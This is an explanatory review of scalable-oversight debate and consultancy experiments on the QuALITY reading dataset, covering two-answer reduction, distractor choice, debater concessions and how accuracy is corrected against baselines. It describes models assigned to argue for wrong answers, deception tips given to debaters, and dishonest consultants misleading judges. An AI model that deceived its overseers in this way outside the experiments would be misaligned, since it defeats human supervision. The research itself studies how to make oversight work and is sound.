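# Reducing four-option story questions to two-answer comparisons in oversight experiments

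## What the experiments ask and why they keep only two answers

Scalable oversight is the study of how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers test oversight methods on questions whose answers they already know. They withhold some information from a judge, let the judge use the method under test, and count how often the judge picks the right answer. Many of these experiments use QuALITY, a dataset of four-option multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Most experimenters keep only the correct answer and one wrong option, called a distractor. This two-answer reduction affects what an accuracy figure means, how many questions an experiment needs, and what reasoning the judge has to do.

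Pang, Parrish and colleagues, in their slides on *QuALITY*, show a question about a story in which a Dr. Lessing is writing a book. It asks which option best represents his worries about the book. In paraphrase, the options are:

- A. He dreads the time that revision will take.
- B. He fears that having to prove his claims will cost him his objectivity.
- C. He has begun to doubt that he is qualified to publish such a book.
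- D. He does not see how to publish the facts and leave out the confusing material about the boy.

The correct answer is B. An experimenter who thinks D is the most tempting of the three wrong answers keeps B and D. The judge then decides whether Lessing fears for his objectivity or is at a loss over the boy, and nobody has to argue that he is worried about his schedule.

The judge can be a person or a language model. In a hidden-passage experiment, the judge cannot read the story, or sees only the parts that someone else quotes, and relies on helpers who have the whole text. This setup is artificial, since a human judge could answer most of the questions by reading for about 25 minutes. It represents a future in which an AI system has information that its supervisor cannot look up.

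Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two advocates argue for opposing answers before the judge, and each has a motive to expose the other's false claims. The proposal rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) added a baseline called consultancy, in which the judge can question a single advocate who is assigned the correct answer only half the time. They meant this as a worst case of training on human ratings, where a model may learn to sound truthful without being so. Consultancy also resembles ordinary use of a chatbot, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares it to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

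A decomposition tree has no advocates. Someone splits the question into subquestions, separate workers answer them, and the person or model at the top combines the replies and chooses an option. For the Lessing question, one worker might report what he says about proving his claims and another what he says about the boy. The experiments described below are all debates, but anyone who builds a tree on QuALITY must also decide whether to use four options or two.

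### The making of QuALITY

For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wanted questions that a reader cannot answer by skimming. They collected 381 texts, of which 285 are stories from the free online library Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction. The rest are magazine articles and other nonfiction. The average text has 5,159 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) and the longest has 7,759. The team hired 22 freelance writers, most of them with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers worked on each text, and each of them read all of it and wrote ten four-option questions. Writers earned a bonus for questions that proved hard but fair, which gave them a reason to write good distractors.

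Five annotators then answered each question under a time limit. They read the question and options first, then saw the text for 40 seconds, long enough to skim or search for a keyword, and had five more seconds to answer. Later papers simplify this to 45 seconds with the story.

Other annotators had no time limit. Three of them checked each question in the training set, and five checked each question in the development and test sets. They read the text carefully, answered the questions, and after each one also answered three questions about it:

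- whether it had a single best answer;
- how much of the text a reader needs in order to answer it;
- which of the options they had not selected was the best distractor, in other words the one that might tempt a careless reader.

Pang and colleagues kept a question if a strict majority agreed on the answer and a majority found the question answerable and unambiguous. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 passed. The hard subset is the 3,360 of these (49.9%) that most of the speed annotators got wrong. It leans towards fiction, since 54.7% of the Gutenberg questions are hard, compared with 40.0% of those on articles from the magazine *Slate*.

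Later experimenters often use "hard" in a narrower sense. Michael and colleagues describe the subset as the questions that every untimed annotator answered correctly, although the original definition requires only a majority. They also dropped questions that annotators thought could be answered from a sentence or two. Two experiments on "hard QuALITY questions" can therefore draw on noticeably different pools.

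The best-distractor vote also needs care. Pang and colleagues collected it as feedback for the question writers, not to decide which questions to keep. Annotators often disagreed about the best distractor. The median Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.21 for the combined answers to this question and 0.71 for the reading questions. In the training set, only three people voted on each question, so each could name a different option. And because annotators chose from the options they had not selected, someone who had answered wrongly could vote for the correct answer as the best distractor.

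Experimenters usually try to keep the strongest distractor, the wrong option most likely to be mistaken for the correct one. The vote is one way to find it, and the rules differ between experiments.

### The debate experiments of 2022 to 2024

The first two experiments came from the New York University group that had made the dataset. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 writers to read the stories and argue for one of two options. Arguments were at most 500 characters long and came with one to three snippets from the text. The judges, 194 crowdworkers, had 90 seconds with the arguments, the snippets and the entire story, so the experiment limited their time with the passage rather than hiding it. Over three rounds, the same workers also judged questions with only the story and the snippets,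 and with the story alone, so that the team could tell what the arguments added. No worker judged the same question under more than one condition.

The two sides in that study never answered each other, and the team suspected this was why the arguments had not helped. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore reused the arguments and hired ten writers to add a rebuttal to each. This time 16 judges, picked for their performance in a pilot, had up to five minutes per judgment. They answered on a seven-point slider whose middle position meant abstaining. Again, the arguments did not help the judges answer the questions.

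Michael and colleagues removed the judge's access to the story and let the two sides respond to each other in rounds. Their 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on the university's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The team also ran sessions in which GPT-4 argued and a person judged. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of certified quotation, so each round revealed at most 1.8% of a story on average. After every round, the judge reported a probability for each answer and either asked for another round or stopped.

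At the AI company Anthropic, Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, replaced all the people with versions of the language model Claude 2 and called the task "Hidden Passage QuALITY". The same model wrote one opening argument for each answer, without seeing the opposing argument, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. The judge model received the question, the two answers and the two arguments. Radhakrishnan then trained the debater by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, and later trained the judge alongside it. The experiment used 500 questions for testing and 1,586 for training, a total of 2,086, which is the size of QuALITY's development set. It therefore appears to have used the whole set, including easy questions and magazine articles, even though the judge's instructions stated that most speed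 annotators had failed every question.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) is the study that later work copied most closely. Each debate had three rounds and a 900-word limit on the transcript, and each debater could read what the other had written in earlier rounds. Both language models and people served as judges. All the questions were hard ones about science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg. The larger set for model judges had 400 questions, and the final test with human judges had 47. No human judge could see two questions about the same story.

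In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) then widened the range to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, and put them all into a two-answer form. Their judges were models, mostly weaker than the debaters. For QuALITY, they reused the 400 two-answer questions that Khan and colleagues had prepared.

| Experiment | Who argued | Who judged | What the judge could see of the story |
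|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, April 2022, single-turn | Hired writers | 194 crowdworkers | All of it for 90 seconds, plus snippets |
| Parrish and colleagues, October 2022, two-turn | Hired writers | 16 selected freelancers | All of it within a five-minute limit, plus snippets |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People, mostly competitive debaters; GPT-4 | People | Certified quotations only |
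| Radhakrishnan, 2023 | Claude 2 | Claude 2 | Quotations marked verified or unverified |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Several models, chiefly GPT-4-Turbo | Models and people | Quotations marked verified or unverified |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Chiefly Gemini Pro 1.5 | Four models from Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 | Quotations marked verified or unverified |

The last row describes the QuALITY part of a larger study. Michael, Khan and Kenton and their colleagues ran consultancies as well as debates.

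These experiments and the models they used are now old, but the format has lasted. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) bases its debates on those of Kenton and colleagues and runs them on QuALITY and other datasets, so it very probably inherited the two-answer questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) notes that many studies use QuALITY but that its reading task is not particularly complex. The human judges in that study answer questions that require specialised knowledge, and about half of the judges already hold the correct belief before the debate begins.

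Some recent work doesn't use hidden text. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees a problem and one proposed answer and has to decide whether the answer is right. But two choices with an argument for each are still a natural layout. Some participants in *Confirmation bias* (2025) saw this layout, with a button that made an assistant argue for either choice.

### Why two answers

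The authors defend the reduction only briefly. Some of the reasons below are theirs, and others are inferences from how they built their experiments.

The simplest reason for keeping two answers is that two debaters can defend only two. Michael and colleagues mention briefly that their debates consider only two answer choices, so they use the correct one and a distractor. The research agenda behind Radhakrishnan's experiments, which Samuel Bowman and Tamera Lanham drafted, makes "two-player debate on a two-choice question" one of its defining features. Neither text explains why there should be two debaters. But with two, showing all four options gains little, because a judge who knows that one debater is right can rule out the two undefended options before reading the debate.

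Even starting odds are another stated reason, but for the design of consultancy rather than for the removal of two options. Michael and colleagues have the consultant defend the wrong answer exactly half the time because this puts the prior odds at 50/50, as in debate. Khan and colleagues run every consultancy both ways and give the same figure. Defending the correct answer half the time gives even odds only when there are two answers. Suppose the judge sees four options, and the consultant defends the correct one half the time and a randomly chosen wrong one otherwise. A judge who knows this rule should give the defended answer a probability of 1/2 before hearing any argument, and each of the others 1/6. The judge can then be right half the time by always agreeing, while a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. If the consultant instead chooses evenly among all four options,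 the odds are even again, but the consultant defends a wrong answer in three sessions out of four. With two answers, the consultant can defend the correct one in half the sessions without the choice giving the judge any information about which answer is correct.

Even when both answers are equally likely to be correct by design, a judge may start out favoring one because it sounds more plausible. These hunches were weak for human judges working with science fiction. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges' initial probabilities were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. A judge's accuracy from the question and answers alone is measured separately, and for some judges it is well above 50%.

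Two answers also make it easy to set the debaters' interests against each other. Radhakrishnan rewarded them with the difference between the judge's logits, the raw scores that a model gives to its possible outputs. If the judge gives scores *a* and *b* to the two answers, the rewards are

r(A) = *a* − *b* and r(B) = *b* − *a*.

The two debaters' rewards add up to zero whatever the judge thinks, so the game is zero-sum. Early runs added a second reward for general quality, which broke the exact symmetry and turned out to be unnecessary. Michael and colleagues scored a debater by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. Under this rule the game is still strictly competitive, because one side gains only when the other loses, but it is not zero-sum, because the total varies. The total is −2 when the judge is at 50/50 (−1 each) and about −3.47 at 90/10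 (−0.15 and −3.32).

With four answers and four advocates, an experimenter could still design rewards that add up to zero, but the debaters would no longer be directly opposed. A debater could gain by taking reward from the weakest rival and leaving the strongest alone, and two debaters might both profit from attacking a third. None of the papers gives this as a reason for dropping two options. It is an inference from the rewards used in the experiments, though a fairly safe one for anyone who plans to train debaters.

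Saving effort is another inferred reason, and probably an important one where people write the arguments. Parrish and colleagues released 2,944 arguments from their single-turn study, half of them for correct answers. Covering all four options would have doubled that number, and much of the extra work would have gone into options nobody could defend well. The number of rebuttals grows faster. If every debater answers every opponent, going from two debaters to four raises it from two to twelve.

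Four options would also give the judge more to read. Khan and colleagues allowed each of two debaters 150 words in each of three rounds, for a total of 900 words. Four debaters would produce 1,800 words under the same limit, or would have to be held to 75 words a turn to keep the total at 900. Radhakrishnan pointed out that a judge with four arguments would probably also see much more information about the passage, and called the effect of reducing the options to two unclear. Radhakrishnan guessed that four options would lower absolute accuracy but improve accuracy relative to some of the baselines.

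Finally, a shared format makes results easier to compare. Kenton and colleagues included QuALITY partly to compare their results with existing work, and they based their prompts on those of Khan and colleagues where possible. They do not say why all nine tasks had to have two answers. One likely reason is that BoolQ, another of their datasets, consists of yes-or-no questions, so two was the most answers that every task could have.

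## Choosing which wrong answer to keep

Each QuALITY question has three wrong answers, and some are very easy to rule out. Two experiments that reduce the same questions to two answers can therefore differ in difficulty if they keep different wrong answers.

Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, give the usual guideline for exam writers that a distractor works if about 5% of examinees choose it, except on very easy questions, which more than 90% answer correctly. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Assessing Distractors in Multiple-Choice Tests*, say that distractors should be wrong, plausible and different from one another. The last requirement doesn't apply when only one distractor is left. The other two can conflict, because a wrong answer often becomes more plausible as it gets closer to being right.

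The 5% guideline is hard to apply to QuALITY, where only five annotators answered each question under a time limit. A distractor that 5% of all readers would choose has about a 77% chance of being chosen by none of the five, so a count of zero does not prove it useless. The guideline is also lenient. It is used to remove test options that almost nobody chooses, while a debate experiment needs a wrong answer that someone can defend for several rounds.

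An invented example shows how the selection rules differ. The question is why a captain in a story turns her ship around. Five hurried readers answer it. Five untimed readers all answer it correctly, and each then votes for the best distractor. A language model also reads the story and gives each option a probability.

| Option | Hurried readers who chose it | Untimed votes for best distractor | Model's probability |
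|---|---|---|---|
| A. She expects the crew to mutiny | 1 | 3 | 0.16 |
| B. The ship is short of fuel | 3 | 1 | 0.09 |
| C. She has realised that the distress call is a recording (correct) | 1 | none | 0.70 |
| D. The company has ordered her home | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |

### The selection rules

Michael and colleagues kept the distractor that untimed readers most often voted the best, which here is A. Khan and colleagues also used the best distractor, as did Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, which trained a small open model to debate copies of itself. The first two teams used only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, so none of those readers could have voted for the correct answer as the best distractor.

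Ties are still possible. If one of A's three voters had named B instead, A and B would have two votes each and D one, so "most votes" would not pick a single distractor. Michael and colleagues drew 59% of their questions from the training set, with three untimed readers per question, and 41% from the development set, with five. Three people voting at random would each name a different distractor 22% of the time, and five would tie for first place 37% of the time. An experimenter should expect a fair number of ties, because the real voters, though not random, agreed so little about the best distractor. The experimenter could sensibly break a tie by keeping the distractor that hurried readers chose more often, or could drop the question. Either is fine if the experimenter decides before seeing any judge's answers.

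In their single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues accepted a distractor if at least three of the five hurried readers had chosen it or more than half of the untimed readers had voted for it. They discarded any question with no such distractor. In about half of the questions they kept, the distractor met both criteria.

In the invented question, B qualifies through hurried readers' errors and A through untimed votes, and the published rule doesn't determine which to keep. If one untimed vote moves from A to B, only B qualifies. If one hurried reader also switches from B to D, neither qualifies and the question is dropped, although four of the five hurried readers still got it wrong. So a question can belong to QuALITY's hard subset and fail both tests, because the hurried readers' mistakes are spread over several options.

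Kenton and colleagues generally turn multiple-choice datasets into two-answer tasks by a much simpler rule, keeping the correct answer and a random wrong one. Under that rule, A, B and D would each have a one in three chance of being kept, even though no hurried reader chose D. QuALITY was an exception because the questions reused from Khan and colleagues were already paired with the best distractor. Kenton and colleagues' appendix lists "plausible incorrect answers" among the advantages of QuALITY.

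The team chose or created wrong answers differently across its nine tasks. For QuALITY, it used the most tempting wrong answers available, while for MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, it chose them at random. It created wrong answers for two other tasks. For grade-school mathematics, it used model-written programs that ran but gave the wrong result, and for a logic task, it negated statements in a correct chain of reasoning. A gap in judge accuracy between two of these tasks may therefore come partly from the wrong answers, not just from the subject or what the judge could read.

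Experimenters can also choose the wrong answer by its position in the list. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) ran debates between models on hard QuALITY questions to find out which debating instructions work best. They kept the option that comes right after the correct one in the dataset, which in the invented question is D. If the correct answer is last, presumably the list starts again from the top. If QuALITY's writers put their options in no particular order, this amounts to a random choice that anyone can reproduce. Song and Park similarly cut a five-option dataset to four options by removing the last one, or the one before it if the last was correct. Neither method accounts for how tempting an option is.

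None of these oversight experiments selected distractors by a model's answer probabilities, but the method is easy to borrow from research on exams. Raina and colleagues had a model read a passage and assign probabilities to the four options, then used the share assigned to the distractors as a measure of plausibility. An experimenter could keep the distractor with the highest probability, which is A in the invented question. This takes little effort and seldom produces a tie.

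Using one model's ranking to choose the wrong answer has two weaknesses. First, models may disagree about the distractors in any one question. Song and Park measured how evenly each of three small open models spread its leftover probability over the options it had not picked, and found almost no correlation between models from question to question. They therefore use the measure to describe whole benchmarks, not single questions. Their benchmarks didn't include QuALITY, and the measure doesn't directly show which distractor came first, but the result is a reason for caution about relying on one model's ranking. Second, if the same model later serves as judge, it may look worse than an equally good judge from another family, because the experimenter has selected the wrong answers it is most likely to pick.

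### Accuracy under the two criteria of Parrish and colleagues

Parrish and colleagues used two criteria for distractors, one based on hurried errors and the other on untimed votes. They reported judges' accuracy separately for distractors that met both criteria, only the first, or only the second. The judges had 90 seconds with the story, with or without the writers' snippets and arguments.

| What the judge had | Both criteria | Hurried errors only | Untimed votes only |
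|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Story and snippets | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Story, snippets and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

The judges did worst on the distractors that only the untimed readers had picked out. With the story alone, they were 7.7 percentage points less accurate on these than on the distractors that only hurried readers had fallen for. The gap was 1.7 points with snippets and 3.5 points with snippets and arguments.

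The authors were puzzled that accuracy was highest on the distractors chosen for hurried errors. Judging with the story alone is almost the same task as the one the hurried readers had done for QuALITY, so the options that had fooled those readers should have been the hardest for the new judges too. The authors point out that their judges had more time and "two fewer answer options", which left fewer words to search the story for and made the task substantially easier. But they say this doesn't explain the result, and they have no compelling explanation for it.

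The two groups of readers may have fallen for different things. A distractor may catch a hurried reader because it repeats a striking word from the story, and a judge with 90 seconds and only two answers to compare can often find the passage and see the mistake. A distractor that tempts someone who has read the whole story is more likely to be close to the truth, and a quick search will not expose it. Chance also plays a part, since three errors out of five is a small sample and some of those distractors were probably weaker than they looked. Chance would explain why the new judges found those distractors easier than expected, but not why they found them easier than the others.

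The authors also doubt that the writers made better arguments for the distractors favored by untimed readers, because the gap appears even when judges saw no arguments. Better arguments may still have contributed, though. Adding arguments to the snippets lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on those distractors, by 2.8 points on those chosen only because hurried readers picked them, and by 1.6 points on those that met both criteria. These differences are small and reported without error bars. The released data cover about 1,470 questions, half of which met both criteria, so the other two groups probably averaged a few hundred questions each. A difference of one or two points between groups of that size means little, though the 7.7-point gap is harder to attribute to chance.

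The table modestly supports using untimed votes to find harder distractors, but its data come from judges who could search the story. In a hidden-passage experiment, a distractor is hard to reject if a debater can find good quotations for it, and the table can't show which rule is better at finding such distractors.

### Debaters who give up

A weak distractor causes another problem when a language model has to defend it. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters and consultants often conceded, abandoning the answer they had been assigned, sometimes even when told not to. The researchers attribute this to the models' training on human ratings, which encourages honesty. Concessions were much more common among models assigned the wrong answer, and they make the judge's task trivial.

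The effect on accuracy is simple to work out. Let *c* be the share of debates in which the debater with the wrong answer concedes, and *a* the judge's accuracy in the remaining debates. If the judge is always right after a concession, then

measured accuracy = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*.

With *a* at 70% and *c* at 10%, the measured accuracy is 73%. The extra three points come from the debater's reluctance to argue for a falsehood, not from the judge weighing two cases. A debater that always gives up when assigned the wrong answer would produce a perfect score. Khan and colleagues point out that such a protocol would be useless where nobody has labels and the model does not know the correct answer. It would also fail to measure how well a judge does against a model that is willing to deceive, which is the case oversight researchers worry about.

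The rate of concessions depended on details of the setup. Rewording a small part of the consultant's instructions led to concessions on an extra 3% of the questions. Concessions also became more frequent when a second model criticised each draft argument before the debater revised it, since the criticism could call for evidence that did not exist. When the team gave the debater with the wrong answer its own instructions, with tips on deception, judge accuracy rose, but usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. The team went back to identical instructions for both sides and tuned them to make debaters more persuasive on either side, without regard to judge accuracy.

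They chose the best distractor partly to prevent concessions. A story of about 7,000 tokens usually contains quotations that make the most tempting wrong answer look true, so a debater assigned that answer can quote them and seldom refuses to defend it. On MMLU and a set of algebra problems, where a wrong answer may have no support, changing the instructions did not solve the problem. In the invented question, D would be the riskiest choice because, if the company never contacts the captain, a debater defending D has to make up evidence or concede.

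This advice comes from people who spent months on their debaters' instructions, but they do not compare concession rates for strong and weak distractors on the same questions. Their explanation is still plausible, and the risk is greatest for experimenters who pick distractors at random or by position. They also used models from 2023. Newer models may concede more or less often, so experimenters need to count concessions again with the models they use. Khan and colleagues caught many of their debaters' concessions by reading transcripts and acting as judges themselves.

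Parrish and colleagues considered a wrong answer harder to argue for, so they paid human writers a bonus of 50 cents for each judge who chose a wrong answer the writer had defended, and 10 cents for each judge who chose a correct one.

### Filtering the questions

Before choosing a distractor, the experimenter has to decide which questions to admit. Khan and colleagues kept a question about their science fiction stories only if it met five conditions:

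- every untimed reader chose the correct answer;
- fewer than half of the hurried readers did;
- every untimed reader called the question answerable and unambiguous;
- the untimed readers' average rating of how much of the text it requires was at least 1.5, which removes most questions that a sentence or two would settle;
- the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct was also the one that the annotators chose by majority.

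The second and fourth conditions keep the questions difficult. The others guard against wrong or disputed labels, and are much stricter than QuALITY's own requirement of a majority. According to Pang and colleagues, individual untimed readers called hard questions answerable and unambiguous 92.8% of the time, and easy ones 95.1%. If readers objected independently, requiring unanimity would remove about 20% of the hard questions with three readers and 31% of those with five. The real losses are probably smaller, because objections tend to fall on the same questions. Still, unanimity is harder to reach in the development set, where each question had more readers.

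The team allowed at most five questions per story in the sets for model judges. The limit for human judges was one, which left 200 usable questions.

Filters based on these ratings can't catch questions that make sense only with all four options. If the correct answer is "all of the above" and the remaining distractor is one of the options above it, both answers are true. If the correct answer is "none of the above", one debater must defend an answer with no content of its own. When either phrase is the distractor, it refers to options that the judge can no longer see. For the experiments with human judges, Khan and colleagues read every question with its two answers and removed those that did not fit the format. They mention this check only for human judges, so a few such questions may remain among the 400 for model judges.

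Reedi and colleagues automated the check by dropping any question with an option containing "all of the", "both are" or "none of the". This filter is quick, and it also catches "all of these" and "none of these". But it would drop a question over a harmless option such as "all of the crew died", and it would miss "neither" or "A and C". With a few hundred questions, reading every pair is safer and takes an afternoon or two.

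### When the strongest distractor is nearly right

The best distractor has some support in the story, which keeps debaters arguing but also makes it the distractor most likely to be defensible. Readers vote for the option that might tempt a careless person, and an answer that is half right, or right on another reading of the story, is very tempting. Choosing the strongest distractor will therefore also tend to select answers that were mislabelled as wrong.

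Suppose, for illustration, that in 4% of questions one distractor is as good as the labelled answer. Choosing a distractor at random keeps the defensible one a third of the time, so about 1.3% of questions become flawed pairs. If the defensible distractor is always the most tempting one, following the votes keeps it every time, and all 4% become flawed pairs. Choosing the strongest distractor can therefore triple the number of flawed pairs, whatever the true rate of defensible distractors. These pairs also limit the accuracy that even a perfect judge can reach.

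The problem does occur in practice. Parrish and colleagues had their writers argue over an average of 14.2 questions per passage, then removed those that QuALITY's annotations showed to be ambiguous, which left 13.3. About 6% of the questions were therefore discarded after the writing and judging were done. Khan and colleagues applied their filters beforehand. Requiring every untimed reader to accept the question is the best protection among the rules described here, but it is incomplete, because readers rated the question as a whole and were never asked whether the distractor they chose as best might also be acceptable.

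A model's probabilities are little help in telling a strong distractor from a second correct answer. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) studied three models built to choose from lists, using lists that contained several correct choices. It reports that the models put most of their probability on one correct choice, even when they ranked every correct choice above every wrong one. Exact copies of the same correct choice received different probabilities. So an option with a probability of 0.16, like A in the invented question, might be a good distractor or an equally correct answer that happened to come second.

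Raina and colleagues therefore check separately that a distractor is wrong. Their model scores each option by itself and rejects a distractor if its probability of being correct exceeds a threshold. When they ran the check on distractors from real English exams, it rejected about 8% in one collection and 13% in another. Many of these rejections must be false alarms, because the exam writers had presumably made sure that nearly all the distractors were wrong. The 2026 study also asked models about each choice separately, which made them worse at identifying the exact set of correct choices in eight of nine model-dataset combinations. Such a check can help an experimenter decide which pairs to reread first, but someone who knows the story still has to judge whether a distractor is wrong.

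## Setting the floor and comparing scores across formats

Reducing a question from four answers to two raises the chance floor from 25% to 50%. The floor depends only on the number of answers, so nobody has to measure it. The blind baseline is the accuracy of a judge who sees only the question and the answers. It also depends on the questions, the wrong answers and the judge, so an experimenter can find it only by running blind judges.

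The blind baseline, a judge's accuracy before reading the debate, matters more than the 50% floor because a debate experiment should show what the judge learns from the debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the true one of two statements 85% of the time before reading a debate about them and 79% afterwards. The second score is well above 50%, but the drop from 85% suggests that the debates did not help this judge and may have hurt its accuracy, although a drop of that size could be chance (p = 0.068).

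Papers use different names for the baseline. Khan and colleagues call it the "naive" judge, Radhakrishnan calls it the "blind judge", and Kenton and colleagues call it "QA without article". Kenton and colleagues say a clear win over this baseline would be strong evidence for debate. Beating consultancy is easier, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. On Kenton and colleagues' tasks with a hidden text, debate beat the blind baseline for three of the four judge models, but the weakest, Gemma 7B, did no better with a debate than without one.

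### What blind judges can guess

Without a debate, Khan and colleagues' model judge got 48% of the questions right, no better than guessing, and their human judges got 60%. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the blind judge got 67.2% before training. Radhakrishnan then trained it on the correct answers to other questions, and it scored 66.0% midway through training and 67.0% at the end.

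Michael and colleagues did not ask judges for a blind choice, but the judges' starting beliefs give some idea of how well they could have guessed. Those beliefs were within five points of 50% in 91% of debates and within 15 points in 97%. If the judges were well calibrated, so that answers they gave a 55% chance were right 55% of the time, they could have guessed at most about 57% of the answers correctly. The figure could be higher if they were underconfident. For example, a judge who always gave the correct answer a 52% chance would get every question right if forced to choose.

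The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between 48% and 67%. Khan and colleagues kept only hard questions about science fiction, partly so that judges could not use knowledge of the real world. In Radhakrishnan's apparently unfiltered set, about a quarter of the questions are about nonfiction and almost half are easy. One of the published debates is about the most foolproof way for a president to carry on an affair. One answer describes a hotel room with a connecting door to an aide's room, and the other says that he needs only his wife's permission. A judge who has not seen the article can reasonably guess the hotel plan, which is correct. Another debate is about whether a character called Dan took someone called Blote to a time machine factory or to a prison, and a blind judge has almost no basis for guessing the answer.

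Results with four options also suggest that hard questions are harder to guess. Pang and colleagues trained several models to answer QuALITY questions without the text. The best model got 43.3% right on the whole test set and 38.2% on the hard subset, against a chance floor of 25%, and every model did worse on the hard subset. A likely reason is that hurried readers who can't find the passage choose whatever sounds plausible, so when most of them get a question wrong, the correct answer is often not the obvious one.

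The choice of distractor should matter too, since a blind judge can rule out a silly answer more easily than a tempting one, but it probably explains little of this gap. Radhakrishnan told the judge that the wrong answer was the most plausible distractor, chosen by combining untimed readers' votes with hurried readers' errors. Khan and colleagues also used a strong distractor, and their blind baseline would probably have been higher with a random one. Very tempting distractors could even push the baseline below 50%, though 48% is too close to 50% to show that this happened.

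A model judge may also remember the story. The Project Gutenberg texts are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues think GPT-4's training data likely included them. This is a problem when the model is a judge, but not when it is a debater, because debaters are meant to know the story. Khan and colleagues ran their blind judge partly to check for this, and found no sign of it in the judge's 48% accuracy, but their result covers only models from 2023 and earlier. In the 2026 study with Claude Sonnet 4, the five proprietary models got between 85% and 93% right before any debate. A judge that already knows so much can leave little room for improvement, though the statements in that study were about scientific and technological developments, not stories.

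Khan and colleagues' human baseline of 60% comes from different questions than their debate results, so comparing the two requires some care. A person can't judge the same question twice without remembering it, so the team ran the blind test on a separate set of 24 questions, collecting 480 judgments, or about 20 per question. With so few questions, each one can move the average by up to four points. If every judge guessed five of the answers correctly and tossed a coin for the other 19, the average would be about 60%. The judges may also have learned what a correct QuALITY answer tends to sound like, since the team ran this test two months after its first experiment with human judges.

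Asking judges for their beliefs before the debate avoids the mismatch, because the same person then answers the same question twice. The 2026 study did this with its human judges, who scored 41.3% before the debate and 57.6% after it. The baseline was low by design, because the team had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. But judges who commit to an answer before the debate may be reluctant to change it.

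### Correcting for the floor

Exam designers use a simple correction to compare scores that have different floors. Suppose a judge knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance *c* of guessing right. The judge's accuracy is then

*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*,

and solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

A judge who guesses on everything gets 0 and a perfect judge gets 1, whatever the number of answers.

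With debates, Khan and colleagues' model judge was right 75.6% of the time, and Radhakrishnan's trained judge 77.7%. If *c* is the 50% chance floor, Khan and colleagues' judge closes 51% of the gap to a perfect score and Radhakrishnan's closes 55%, so Radhakrishnan's looks slightly better. If *c* is the blind baseline, the order reverses. Khan and colleagues' judge closes (75.6 − 48)/(100 − 48), or 53%, and Radhakrishnan's closes (77.7 − 67)/(100 − 67), or 32%.

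With the blind baseline as *c*, the formula gives the share of the blind judge's errors that disappear when the judge sees the debate. This reading no longer requires assuming that judges either know the answer or guess. Khan and colleagues' judge made 52 errors per 100 questions without the debate and about 24 with it, while Radhakrishnan's made 33 and about 22.

| Judge | Blind baseline | With debate | Distance closed from 50% | Blind errors removed |
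|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, model | 48% | 75.6% | 51% | 53% |
| Khan and colleagues, humans | 60% | 88% | 76% | 70% |
| Radhakrishnan, before training | 67.2% | 73.1% | 46% | 18% |
| Radhakrishnan, after training | 67.0% | 77.7% | 55% | 32% |

Radhakrishnan's training looks better in the last two rows than it does from the raw accuracies alone. Accuracy rose by less than five points, but the share of the blind judge's errors that the debates removed rose from 18% to 32%. The blind judge trained on the same questions and did not improve, so the gain very probably came from better arguments and better judging rather than from learning which answers tend to be correct.

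The comparison between the two teams is still rough. Radhakrishnan's figures are averages over debaters of different strengths, and those debaters never answered each other. The errors left at a baseline of 67% may also be harder to remove than those left at 48%, since the blind judge has already answered the easiest questions. A small mistake in measuring the baseline also matters more when the baseline is high. If Radhakrishnan's blind baseline were 68% instead of 67%, the share of errors removed would fall by about two points. At a baseline of 85%, the same one-point mistake can lower it by about four.

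Neither version of the correction shows which way a judge errs. For this reason, the post *When does debate help a weak judge* reports a different measure, macro-F1. Its judges decide whether an answer is correct, and a single advocate can make them more likely to agree with whatever answer they are shown. If half the answers are correct, a judge who always agrees is right 50% of the time, the same as one who tosses a coin. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for "correct" verdicts and one for "incorrect" verdicts. Each score combines how often the judge gives that verdict when it is true with how often the verdict is true when the judge gives it. The coin-tosser gets 0.50 and the judge who always agrees gets 0.33. In consultancy with two answers, an experimenter can get much the same information by reporting accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants. Michael and colleagues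 did this and found that dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time.

### Converting a four-option score

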